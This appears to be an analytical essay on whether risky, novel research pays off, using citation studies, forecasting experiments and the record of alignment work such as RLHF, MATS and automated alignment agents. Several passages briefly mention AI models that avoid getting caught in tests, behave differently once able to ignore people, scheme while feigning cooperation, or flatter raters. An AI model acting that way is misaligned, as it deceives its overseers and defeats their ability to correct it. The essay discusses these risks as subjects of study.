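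This is good evidence that unusual papers have more variable results, but their average advantage is small. By Foster and colleagues' reasoning, a highly novel project would have to succeed nearly 90% as often as an ordinary one to earn as many citations on average. A 49% increase in the odds of reaching the top 1% raises a typical paper's chance from 1% to only about 1.5%.

Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1% in the first two years, but more likely from the fourth year onwards, and their lead kept growing. A three-year count like Foster and colleagues' therefore probably makes risky work look worse than a longer count would. If a longer count raised the citations of jumps by 30% relative to repeats, the break-even success rate would fall from 65% to 50%.

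Highly novel papers' extra chance of reaching the top 1% came from citations in other fields. When Wang and colleagues counted only citations from a paper's own field, the advantage disappeared. But people who recommend long shots in alignment want to solve alignment's own problems. A novel idea useful mainly in another field would score well on total citations without helping to solve them.

### Problems with measuring novelty

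Wang and colleagues' main measure counts a new pair of journals only if another paper cites the same pair within the next three years. This condition is meant to exclude trivial combinations, but it also makes a little success part of the definition of novelty. Wang and colleagues report that their results hold without it. Boyack and Klavans argued in 2014 that differences between disciplines confound the earlier measure of unusual combinations, although Uzzi and colleagues report similar results after controlling for field.

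A more serious problem is that the answer depends on how novelty is measured. *The field factor* groups the measures into four families and notes that no single indicator captures every dimension of novelty. Wang and colleagues mention a 2012 study by Azoulay and others that measured novelty by unusual pairs of medical subject headings. In that study, papers with more unusual pairs reached a wider range of readers but had fewer citations.

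Recent studies disagree in the same way. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026) finds that papers scoring higher on a new measure have more variable citations and a better chance of reaching the top 1%. In the same data, papers scoring higher on some older measures are less likely to reach the top 1%. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) finds no significant link between introducing a new topic and citations over five years, though it links two other kinds of novelty to more citations. Of the three kinds, introducing a new topic is probably the closest to a long shot.

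*Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) distinguishes papers that are early from papers that are far from other work. Early papers, meaning those close to where research was moving, were more than ten percentage points more likely to reach the most-cited quarter. Distance from other research added only 1.6 to 3.4 points. Much of the reward for novelty in economics may therefore go to people who join a growing area early, which isn't the same as taking on a project that will probably fail.

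*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each paper was novel in its theory, methods or results. Papers with only new results had more citations, and were more likely to reach the top 1%, than papers that were new in all three ways. This is evidence against the idea that papers that depart most from earlier work are cited most, but it doesn't show that novelty reduces citations, because both groups were novel.

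Even a perfect measure of novelty would not measure risk. Wang and colleagues illustrate their novelty measure with a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on imaging brain tissue with a slicing device placed inside an electron microscope. Nine of the 171 journal pairs in its reference list were new, and it did not enter the top 1% in biology until 2012. The paper was clearly novel and important, but both devices already existed, and the reference list doesn't show whether Denk and Horstmann had expected the combination to fail. Conversely, someone trying to prove a famous conjecture might cite only the usual mathematics journals despite being very unlikely to succeed.

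### Failures that leave no paper

These studies all compare published papers, which can make risky work look better even if it is worse. Suppose that among both novel and ordinary ideas, half would earn 5 citations if published and half would earn 15. If every ordinary idea is published but only the better half of the novel ones are, published novel papers will average 15 citations and ordinary papers 10. That is a 50% advantage for novel papers, about the size of the one that Foster and colleagues found for jumps. But if unpublished ideas are counted as zeros, novel ideas average only 7.5 citations.

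Funders may filter out some risky research before it starts. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study by Veugelers and colleagues, which found that applicants to the European Research Council, a major public funder, were less likely to win grants if they had a record of risky research. If funders are harder on risky proposals, the ones they fund may be unusually good, and their results would overstate what a typical risky proposal could achieve.

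Journals could filter in the same way, but there is some evidence that they don't. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals, including some rejected ones. Two were the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and the rest covered the physical sciences. The team used Uzzi and colleagues' measure and controlled for factors such as the number of authors and references.

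Editors accepted 32% of the manuscripts. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. Among manuscripts that reviewers had liked equally, editors favoured the more novel ones.

So a higher bar at journals probably doesn't explain why novel papers are cited more. And if risky projects seldom lead to papers, most of the failures must also happen before anyone submits a manuscript. Foster and colleagues' break-even rate depends on the whole path from choosing a project to publication, but the editors' records cover only the last stage.

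The records are also incomplete, because Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure a manuscript's novelty only if some journal eventually published it. About half of the papers that *Cell* rejected are missing from the analysis, probably including the least successful. Among the smaller group of biology submissions with five years of citations, more novel papers had fewer citations, although this depended on which other factors the analysis controlled for. This evidence is weak, but it doesn't support a large average advantage for novelty.

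A proper test would require registering projects when they begin, recording how likely the researchers think each project is to succeed, and following all of them to the end, including those that produce nothing. Without such data, people can defend almost any estimate of how often long shots succeed.

### Why risk-takers crowd the top

Foster and colleagues' most encouraging evidence for long shots comes from articles that winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry published in the 30 years before each award. These articles had a larger share of jumps, and of new relationships between closely connected chemicals, than biomedical articles in general. The most-cited articles showed a similar pattern. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify because they hope for extraordinary recognition.

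Risky work is overrepresented among great successes, but it would be even if it earned less on average than cautious work, because its results vary more. We can calculate how large this effect can be using the model of competing laboratories in O'Connor's *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019).

In each round of the model, every laboratory attempts one project. A conservative laboratory succeeds 80% of the time and earns 1 unit of credit per success, so it averages 0.8 units a round. Each risky laboratory has its own success rate, max(0, c·x² − 0.02), where x is a random number between 0 and 1 and c controls how high the rates can go. With c at 0.2, about a third of risky laboratories never succeed, the best succeed 18% of the time, and the average success rate is about 5%. If a risky success earns 10 units, risky laboratories average about 0.5 units a round, well below the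 0.8 that conservative laboratories average.

A risky laboratory beats the conservative ones in the long run if its success rate is above 8%, as it is for 29% of risky laboratories. Suppose there are 50 laboratories of each kind, and they all run long enough for luck to even out. About 14 risky laboratories would rank at the top, followed by all 50 conservative ones and then the other 35 or so risky ones. The top ten would average about 1.4 units a round. Someone who studied only those ten would conclude that risky research earns nearly twice as much as conservative research, when on average it earns about a third less.

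Prizes select the top of the ranking in much the same way, so the prizewinners' record can't show whether taking risks helped on average. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, are more far-sighted or are just luckier.

O'Connor's model simulates how research habits spread. After each round, it draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory that works in the same style. When a risky success earned 10 units, risk-taking took over the population about as often as caution did, even though it earned less on average. Risk-taking also spread more often when competition was fiercer, because only the very top laboratories then founded new ones. A field could therefore come to admire and teach risky habits that lower its total output.

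The reverse can happen too, since risk-taking spread much less when a successful risk-taker's students started with a random success rate rather than inheriting their teacher's. O'Connor thinks this assumption is often realistic. A student can learn to document salamanders from an expert, but it is less clear that a student of Einstein could repeat his successes.

O'Connor presents the model as an aid to reasoning rather than a measurement of real science, and she chose its payoffs for illustration. It also leaves out large results from ordinary work, such as her example of Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin after mould contaminated his dishes during routine bacteriology. O'Connor says that adding rare successes like this wouldn't change the model's results much. They matter more for the long-shot argument, because a careful researcher who might make a major discovery by chance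 gives up less by avoiding gambles.

A researcher who wants to imitate a famous risk-taking laboratory faces the same problem as the students in the model. The laboratory's record is evidence about its own success rate, which may come from skill, equipment or a good choice of problem. A researcher who copies only its willingness to take risks should expect the average risk-taker's result, which in this example is about 0.5 units a round rather than 1.4.

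## Whether high-impact research can be recognised in advance

To do better than the average risk-taker, a researcher has to recognise a good long shot before starting it. Most studies of foresight test the easier task of judging finished papers. Reviewers of a finished paper can already see whether the idea worked, so their success is weak evidence that anyone could have chosen the right project two years earlier.

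In many of these studies, forecasters judge which of two projects did better. If forecasts and the logarithms of outcomes are jointly normal with a correlation of r, a forecaster puts a random pair in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 53% for a correlation of 0.1, 60% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.5. Researchers often test forecasters on pairs where one project did much better than the other, which are easier to order than random pairs.

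### People and grant proposals

The earliest forecasts of research impact are about people. Daniel and Todd cite a 2018 study of International Mathematical Olympiad contestants, in which Agarwal and Gaulé found that each extra point scored was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations. At that rate, ten extra points would be associated with about 55% more citations. Sinatra and colleagues could also predict physicists' later h-index from their first 20 or 50 papers. Daniel and Todd warn that this prediction may work largely because old papers keep gaining citations, which is easier to foresee than the quality of new papers.

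In the physics model, the lasting personal factor Q accounts for about 18% of the variance in log citations, so even knowing a researcher's Q exactly would leave most of the variance unexplained. Q would correlate with the success of the researcher's next paper at about 0.43. Because Q is the same for every project a researcher is considering, it would not help to choose between them.

In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared review scores with later output for more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The link held after they controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so reviewers seemed to be judging more than the applicants' track records.

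Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-analysed the same data, keeping only grants with scores in the best 20% because modern funding decisions usually depend on differences within that range. They found that the scores of these grants were poor predictors of productivity.

Both analyses can be right, because a small average difference is easy to detect across so many grants but may be of little use for choosing between two proposals. If the natural logarithm of a grant's citations has a standard deviation of between 1 and 1.5, a 15% difference implies a correlation of 0.11 to 0.16 between scores and citations. The better-scored of two grants would then receive more citations 54% or 55% of the time.

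Looking only at the highest-scoring proposals also weakens the correlation between scores and outcomes. A correlation of 0.3 across all applications would fall to about 0.15 within the top fifth. Neither analysis could measure the correlation across all applications, because nobody knows what most of the rejected projects would have produced. Reviewers may be good at rejecting hopeless proposals, but that does little to help a funder choose among ten that all look promising.

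### Ideas before the experiment

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict, without seeing the results, which of two competing methods in an AI conference paper had won on most of the paper's tests. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

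They also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The trained system was right on 64.4% of the same pairs, but the difference is only seven pairs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The experts also agreed less than the reported figure suggests. On average they sided with the majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with agreement between conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would side with it 69% of the time on average.

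Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a much smaller model. It reached 77.1% within NLP, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. Wen and colleagues used the same rule, so the untrained models they describe as no better than chance, at around 52%, may have had some skill.

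Mule and colleagues trained and tested their model on different ideas from the same years, so it could learn from other papers which kinds of method were winning at the time. The 77.1% is therefore not quite a forecast. The same model scored 46% on 705 pairs from outside NLP, all involving papers from 2024 or later. Those pairs were newer, came from unfamiliar fields and included close contests, so it isn't clear which difference lowered the score most. Wen and colleagues' system also did worse on unpublished ideas that other researchers had implemented, scoring 63.6%.

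Forecasters in these tests also start with a goal, a way to measure success and two methods that somebody thought worth running. A long shot in alignment may have none of these. Predicting which of two methods will score higher on a known benchmark is useful for incremental work, but it doesn't show whether solving the problem would matter.

### Judging proposals in AI safety

The closest evidence from alignment is about whether researchers agree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to score 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. When researchers compared two proposals for the same research question, they agreed on which was better 53% of the time.

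If ratings are roughly normal, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' ratings. If a researcher's errors are independent of other people's, their ratings can correlate with the true value at no more than about 0.3, the square root of 0.09. This limit is rough because the sample is small and because one model wrote all the proposals, which may have made them unusually similar in quality.

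The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues report that overall agreement was no higher afterwards, at 49%. Agreement was 68% where a researcher reported strong confidence, so these researchers could sometimes tell when their opinions were reliable, but they reported strong confidence in only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

The reviewers in *TASTE* had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered view, and a funder would normally spend longer. But some of the reviewers' disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and more reading time might not have settled those.

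Baig and colleagues tested language models on 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. These figures measure agreement, and nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have produced anything valuable. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses human judgement as its target. It labels 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions, with the soundness scores that reviewers gave the papers.

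### Reviewers of finished papers

Reviewers disagree a lot even when they can see the results. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and they repeated the experiment in 2021. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina et al., 2025) reports that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers accepted in 2021.

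The conference accepted roughly a quarter of submissions, so a second committee choosing at random would have rejected three-quarters of the first one's picks. We would expect the observed rejection rate of one half if the two committees' judgements correlated at a little over 0.5. By the same square-root rule, a committee's judgement could then correlate with a paper's later impact at no more than about 0.7.

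The actual correlation may be far lower. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) checked the citations of papers from the 2014 experiment seven years later. They found no correlation between review scores and citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which would weaken the correlation, but a search for exceptional work also takes place within that range.

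### Authors ranking their own papers

Authors might know things about their papers that reviewers don't. In January 2023, just after the submission deadline for ICML, another large AI conference, Su and colleagues asked every author with multiple submissions to rank them by quality. Before seeing any reviews, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. The team matched 1,527 of these papers to citation records and counted their citations from July 2023 to November 2024.

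The papers that authors ranked highest averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked lowest. The ratio was about the same among papers the conference accepted (27.4 and 13.8) and those it rejected (12.4 and 6.4). Most of the difference came from a few papers, though. Among accepted papers, the median was eight citations for the highest-ranked and six for the lowest-ranked.

Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, and five were ranked last by at least one. A paper can easily be ranked first by luck, because an author with two papers has to put one of them first and a paper with several authors has several chances. Last places are a fairer baseline, since random rankings would produce about as many lasts as firsts. Excluding the one paper in both groups leaves 16 ranked first and four ranked last. A split at least that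 uneven would happen by chance about once in 85 tries, so the authors probably had some foresight about the extremes.

Su and colleagues also conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. Among accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. Counting that paper once and then removing it leaves averages of about 24 citations for the highest-ranked papers and 14 for the lowest-ranked using authors' rankings, and 26 and 14 using reviewers' final scores. The authors' advantage is clearer among rejected papers, where the reviewers' favourites averaged 10.0 citations and their least favourites 9.2.

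#### Promotion and timing

Authors may make their predictions come true by promoting their favourites. However, Su and colleagues found that the favourites were still cited more after removing self-citations, and that they had appeared online only four days earlier than the other papers on average. The favourites already had more citations within two months of the conference, too soon for publicity there to have produced many of them.

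That argument rules out promotion at the conference but not before it. More than half of the submissions were online before authors received their reviews, so authors had months to give talks and publicise the work. Some authors also knew how earlier readers had reacted, because a quarter of the papers were online before the deadline and other conferences had already rejected some of the low-ranked ones. Using that information is good forecasting, but it differs from recognising from the idea alone that a paper will matter.

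Sixteen months is also a short time to judge importance. The runaway physics papers described earlier were still gaining citations after 25 years, and highly novel papers tend to start slowly. A short window favours papers that meet an immediate need, so the ranking could closely match what the field wanted in 2023 but poorly predict what it will value in 2040.

### Whether models predict value or popularity

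Language models can now predict citations quite well from a title and abstract. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. Their best model picked the more-cited paper 83% of the time, both on the main test and on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 82% on the main test.

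An abstract usually describes what the researchers found, so the model was tested on finished work. The test also excluded pairs of papers with similar impact, so the 83% figure overstates how well the model would rank randomly chosen papers.

Several results suggest that the model has learned more than which names and topics attract citations. Training still improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when the two papers it compared shared a senior author or had closely matched topics. Although it was trained to predict citations, it also identified the conference submission that reviewers had scored higher in 88.5% of pairs.

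The model did nearly as well (86.3%) at predicting which paper had received more online attention. This could be because important papers attract readers of every kind, or because the model has learned what makes an abstract appealing. The two explanations are hard to separate because citations, review scores and online attention all reflect what people thought of a paper. A better test would use pairs of papers with similar citation counts in which one result later held up and the other didn't.

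Tong and colleagues also trained a second model to propose research ideas, using a version of the first to judge them. Other language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody has carried out the ideas, so this result shows only how language models rate them.

There may not be a single scientific taste for a model to learn. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven quantum researchers to choose between research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. A model of general preferences scored 0.680 at predicting the researchers' choices, on a scale that gives more weight to confident ones. Adapting it to each person raised the score only to 0.693. With 70 test comparisons, the gain is roughly one more correct answer, which is weak evidence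 that personal taste can be learned. Even if a model perfectly predicted the choices of two experts who disagree about which direction is more valuable, we still wouldn't know which of them is right.

### How much of the tail a chooser can use

These measurements can go directly into the foresight formula, in which the log-sd of expected value is r·s, where r is the forecast correlation and s is the log-sd of outcomes. Grant scores need almost no conversion, because r·s is the 15% difference in citations per standard deviation of score, expressed on a natural-log scale as 0.16.

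If each author in the ICML rankings ranked two papers and citations are lognormal, the higher-ranked papers should average Φ(rs/√2) / (1 − Φ(rs/√2)) times as many citations as the lower-ranked ones. Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, r is the correlation between authors' judgements and log citations, and s is the standard deviation of log citations. A ratio of 2 gives an rs of 0.61. The mean and median citation counts imply an s of about 1.6, so r is nearly 0.4. The correlation would be lower if many authors ranked three or more papers, and the small gap between the medians also suggests a lower figure.

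| What the chooser knows | Log-sd of expected citations | Top-1% share | 99th percentile compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score of a funded grant | 0.16 | 1.5% | 1.4 times |
| A physicist's Q, known exactly | 0.46 | 3.1% | 2.6 times |
| An author's ranking of finished papers | 0.61 | 4.3% | 3.4 times |

Under the same lognormal assumption, the top 1% of the ICML papers would have about 24% of the citations. If citations varied only as much as authors could predict, that share would be about 4%, even though the authors had finished the work and knew it best. The variation that grant scores predict would produce almost no tail. Someone who defends a long shot by citing the skew of finished research is therefore appealing to differences that, on this evidence, people mostly can't see when they choose projects.

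### Whether the tail is unforeseeable

A sceptic could go further and argue that the largest results are unforeseeable in principle, because experts judge a proposal by its resemblance to past successes and the work that changes a field may not resemble them. A correlation measured across ordinary projects would then be no evidence about the extreme ones. The accepted NeurIPS papers are consistent with this view, and so is ICML's most-cited paper, which got a final score of 5 out of 10. The Music Lab results suggest that some of the unpredictability would remain however much people knew. The random-impact rule supports the view less, because it concerns only the timing of a scientist's best paper.

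The ICML rankings are evidence against the strongest version of the view that high-impact research can't be recognised in advance. The papers authors ranked highest were about three times as likely to pass 100 citations as the ones they ranked lowest, a bigger advantage than in median citations, and the most-cited paper was its authors' first choice. So authors could recognise at least some of the highly cited papers once the work was done. There is much less evidence on whether such papers can be recognised before the work starts.

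Even weak foresight can be valuable if comparing options takes few resources. In the earlier example, 100 long shots each have an average 1% chance of producing 50 units, while a safe project has an expected value of 0.8. Suppose success depends on a hidden, normally distributed score, and the top 1% of projects succeed. A reviewer's forecast has a correlation of r with the hidden score, and the reviewer backs the ten projects that look best.

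| Correlation r | Chance of success for each of the ten | Expected value of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.5 units |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.8 units |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 1.1 units |
| 0.3 | 3.1% | 1.5 units |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 2.6 units |

A correlation of about 0.11 is enough for the chosen long shots to match the safe projects, and at 0.3 they are worth nearly twice as much. This suggests that choosing long shots doesn't require a gifted forecaster, but it doesn't show that real reviewers are good enough. The lowest correlation that the grant data imply is also about 0.11, and those grants were mostly for conventional biomedical projects, where reviewers had a record of similar work to learn from. Reviewers are probably worse at judging long shots, so they could fall below the break-even point. The payoff of 50 units is also an assumption.

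Averaging several opinions should help most when reviewers' errors are independent. If reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.09 with one another, as in *TASTE*, and each correlates at 0.2 with the true value, the average of ten would correlate with it at 0.47. But averaging helps only if each reviewer has some foresight, and the majority vote of Wen and colleagues' five experts did no better than chance. Language models could make thousands of comparisons cheaply, but averaging won't remove the mistakes that copies of one model share. Comparing more candidates also worsens the optimizer's curse, in which the top-ranked option tends to be overrated.

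The number of options matters as much as the quality of the forecast. If forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with log impact, and log impact has a standard deviation of 1.5, the project with the best forecast out of 100 has an expected impact nearly three times the average. If each project takes a day to assess and two years to carry out, assessing all 100 adds about a fifth to the time the chosen project takes. A researcher choosing between three ideas of their own, with equally accurate forecasts, gets only about 1.4 times the average. They would probably gain more from collecting other people's ideas than from thinking harder about those three.

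## What the record of alignment research shows about its impact

No one seems to have directly measured how much more the best alignment ideas are worth than the rest. Even a researcher who has collected a hundred ideas and forecasts them well needs to know how large that difference is likely to be. The available studies count papers, average their citations, or assess whether people and grants met expectations. None reports what share of total impact comes from the top 1% of alignment work.

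The largest citation analysis comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which used a machine-learning classifier to find about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, these articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The average doesn't show how skewed the citations are, because it would be 28 whether every article had 28 citations or 1% of them had 2,800 and the rest had none. ETO also defines safety very broadly, so most of these articles may have little to do with alignment.

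The closest evidence of skew comes from research on bias in AI, a neighbouring field. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examines 692 papers with a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. If the counts were lognormal, this gap would imply that the most-cited 1% of papers received a little over 40% of all citations. This estimate is rough because it depends on the assumed distribution and the sample combines medical papers with papers on language models, but it suggests that work on the social effects of AI is at least as skewed as science generally.

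Other surveys measure only the amount of research. *AI safety* (2020) searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019 on topics from privacy to reward hacking. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About three-quarters of the safety papers it found appeared in 2025 or 2026, so most are too new to have a useful citation record.

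Databases also miss work that never becomes a paper. Transformer reports that AI companies began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, and a former OpenAI employee said the review process affected which projects people were willing to take on. If a company uses an unpublished result to make its models safer, that result may matter a great deal and have no citations.

A history of research directions could avoid some of these problems. *A genealogy of AI safety* follows 18 of them through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. Some became mainstream and others faded, and funding often shifted years before or after research attention did. But a direction can survive because funders like it, so its survival is weak evidence that it reduced any risk.

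### Training programmes and grants

MATS is a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes (46% of the total) answered a survey for the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. MATS reports that 68% of respondents had published alignment work during or since the programme, most often as LessWrong posts.

The survey also asked about counterfactual impact, which citation studies almost never do. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Another 10% said the programme had brought it forward by more than six months. These are former fellows' guesses about their own careers, and the people who replied may have done better than those who didn't. The answers also don't show whether the publications were useful.

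A later MATS analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, includes citation counts and covers fellows from more recent cohorts. In the four oldest of these cohorts, 90 of 126 fellows had at least one publication, and the average fellow had about 39 citations. The typical fellow in three of the four cohorts had only one publication, so a few people may well account for most of the citations. The analysis can't confirm this because it doesn't include median citation counts or the share that went to the most-cited fellows.

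The same analysis tested whether a model could predict from application forms who would publish. Given two fellows, only one of whom later published, the model ranked that one higher 72% to 78% of the time. MATS warns that this is probably optimistic, because it tested the model on the same people used to fit it. Like the earlier predictors of scientists' success, the model helps to choose people rather than projects.

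Grantmakers' records might seem more promising, since funders choose grants before seeing the results. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere rated 23 grants from a fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term causes. At least two years after each grant, he searched for what the grantee had done.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
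| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

11 of the 23 grants, with about 40% of the money, met or beat expectations. Sempere found this a little disappointing but suggested that it might be the right level of risk for hits-based giving. He may be right, but we can't tell from the ratings, because "more successful than expected" could mean twice the expected value or a thousand times, and hits-based giving depends on that difference.

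Sempere didn't interview most of the grantees. When he followed up on some who had left little trace online, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Several of the grants weren't for research at all. One of the six best outcomes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. Miles's average audience had grown from about 20,000 views to 107,000, though Sempere points out that the grant's value depends on whether those viewers go on to do anything.

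A survey that asked researchers which earlier results they rely on would measure impact more directly, but it would still measure opinion. In *TASTE*, AI safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than chance. They might agree more about finished work, but people who have spent years on an approach have reasons to remember it as important.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

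The best-known product of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of an AI system's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the system then trained to get high scores from that network. It learned Atari games and movements for simulated robots, including a backflip, with people judging less than 1% of what it did.

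By the definitions used here, the paper looks more like an incremental project than a long shot. Other researchers had already trained systems from human preferences, and the paper presented its main contribution as making this work with deep learning. The team could also check its progress against the games' own scores. A modest success was likely enough to make the project reasonable even if nobody had ever built a chatbot.

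The method had much larger success when OpenAI applied it to language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT followed later that year. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) mentions that Llama 2-Chat, Meta's chatbot, required more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

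An advocate of long shots could reply that the wider research programme was the gamble. In 2017 it was far from obvious that human judgements could steer general-purpose AI systems, and some of the researchers hoped they could. This is a fair point, but it means that whether a project counts as a long shot depends heavily on where one draws its boundary. The same work can be a safe paper and part of a risky agenda, which is a good argument for looking for ambitious agendas that can be divided into safe papers.

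RLHF's citations are an especially poor guide to its effect on risk. Companies use the method to make products more helpful, and a paper about training a more pleasant chatbot will cite it whether or not the chatbot is any safer. Sorting the citing papers by purpose would roughly separate work on safety from work on helpfulness, but it would leave out the method's descendants, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate network to predict them.

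People disagree about whether RLHF's effect was good. It helped developers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Critics say it also made language models commercially useful, which brought in investment and sped up the race to build more powerful ones. RLHF can also teach a model to tell people what they want to hear, because raters tend to reward agreement.

In a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended the work, arguing that it had only a small effect on the pace of AI development, partly because companies could have made useful products with simpler training methods. But the more easily others could have managed without RLHF, the smaller its benefits were too. Alignment's most famous success may therefore have had a counterfactual effect much smaller than its large visible one, and informed people still dispute whether that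 effect was good or bad on balance.

### Why the results are hard to judge

The dispute over RLHF is partly about history, but safety is hard to measure even in a laboratory. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Karnofsky, 2022) gives several reasons. A model that behaves well in tests may have learned to be safe, or it may have learned to avoid getting caught behaving unsafely. A model that behaves well while people are in control may stop doing so once it has the power to ignore them. And today's models may be too limited to show the problems that matter most.

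Some of this evidence may arrive too late to use. If no catastrophe happens, alignment work may have prevented one, or there may have been little danger to begin with. A researcher can show that a method reduced deception in a current model, but estimating how much risk it removed requires a theory of what future models will be like.

Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual work in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Empirical researchers can run experiments that others can repeat. Conceptual researchers ask questions such as which arguments about future AI systems are sound. Often no experiment could settle these questions, so people have to judge the reasoning itself. Many of the projects that Braun calls ambitious, including much of agent foundations, are conceptual, so it may be hard to tell whether they have worked even after they finish.

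Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that empirical work can help. He expects automated researchers to do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate research, whether those methods check its output or the process that produced it. If he is right, some incremental work has a benefit beyond its own results, because it makes ambitious work easier to judge. He adds that the analysis changes if the automated researchers might be scheming, meaning that they pretend to cooperate while pursuing other goals.

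### Cheap attempts at problems with a score

Chen and colleagues provide the best direct comparison of many alignment ideas on the same problems. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

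The team scored methods for each failure on three to five benchmarks. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method therefore scored zero if even one benchmark showed no improvement. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

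For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the paper's rate of about $4 an hour per agent, a team of five would cost roughly $130 for that time, excluding GPUs, while one human idea could cost $1,200.

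The comparison favours the agents, as the paper acknowledges. Their result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, while humans contributed only about four ideas for each failure. If both sets came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would typically be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. Some of the winning score is also luck, because of the optimizer's curse. It can't all be luck, because on every failure the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

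#### How widely the ideas varied

The human ideas varied a lot by this measure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. This variation isn't evidence of a heavy tail, because the score can't exceed 1, which means closing the whole gap, and the geometric mean turns partial successes into complete failures.

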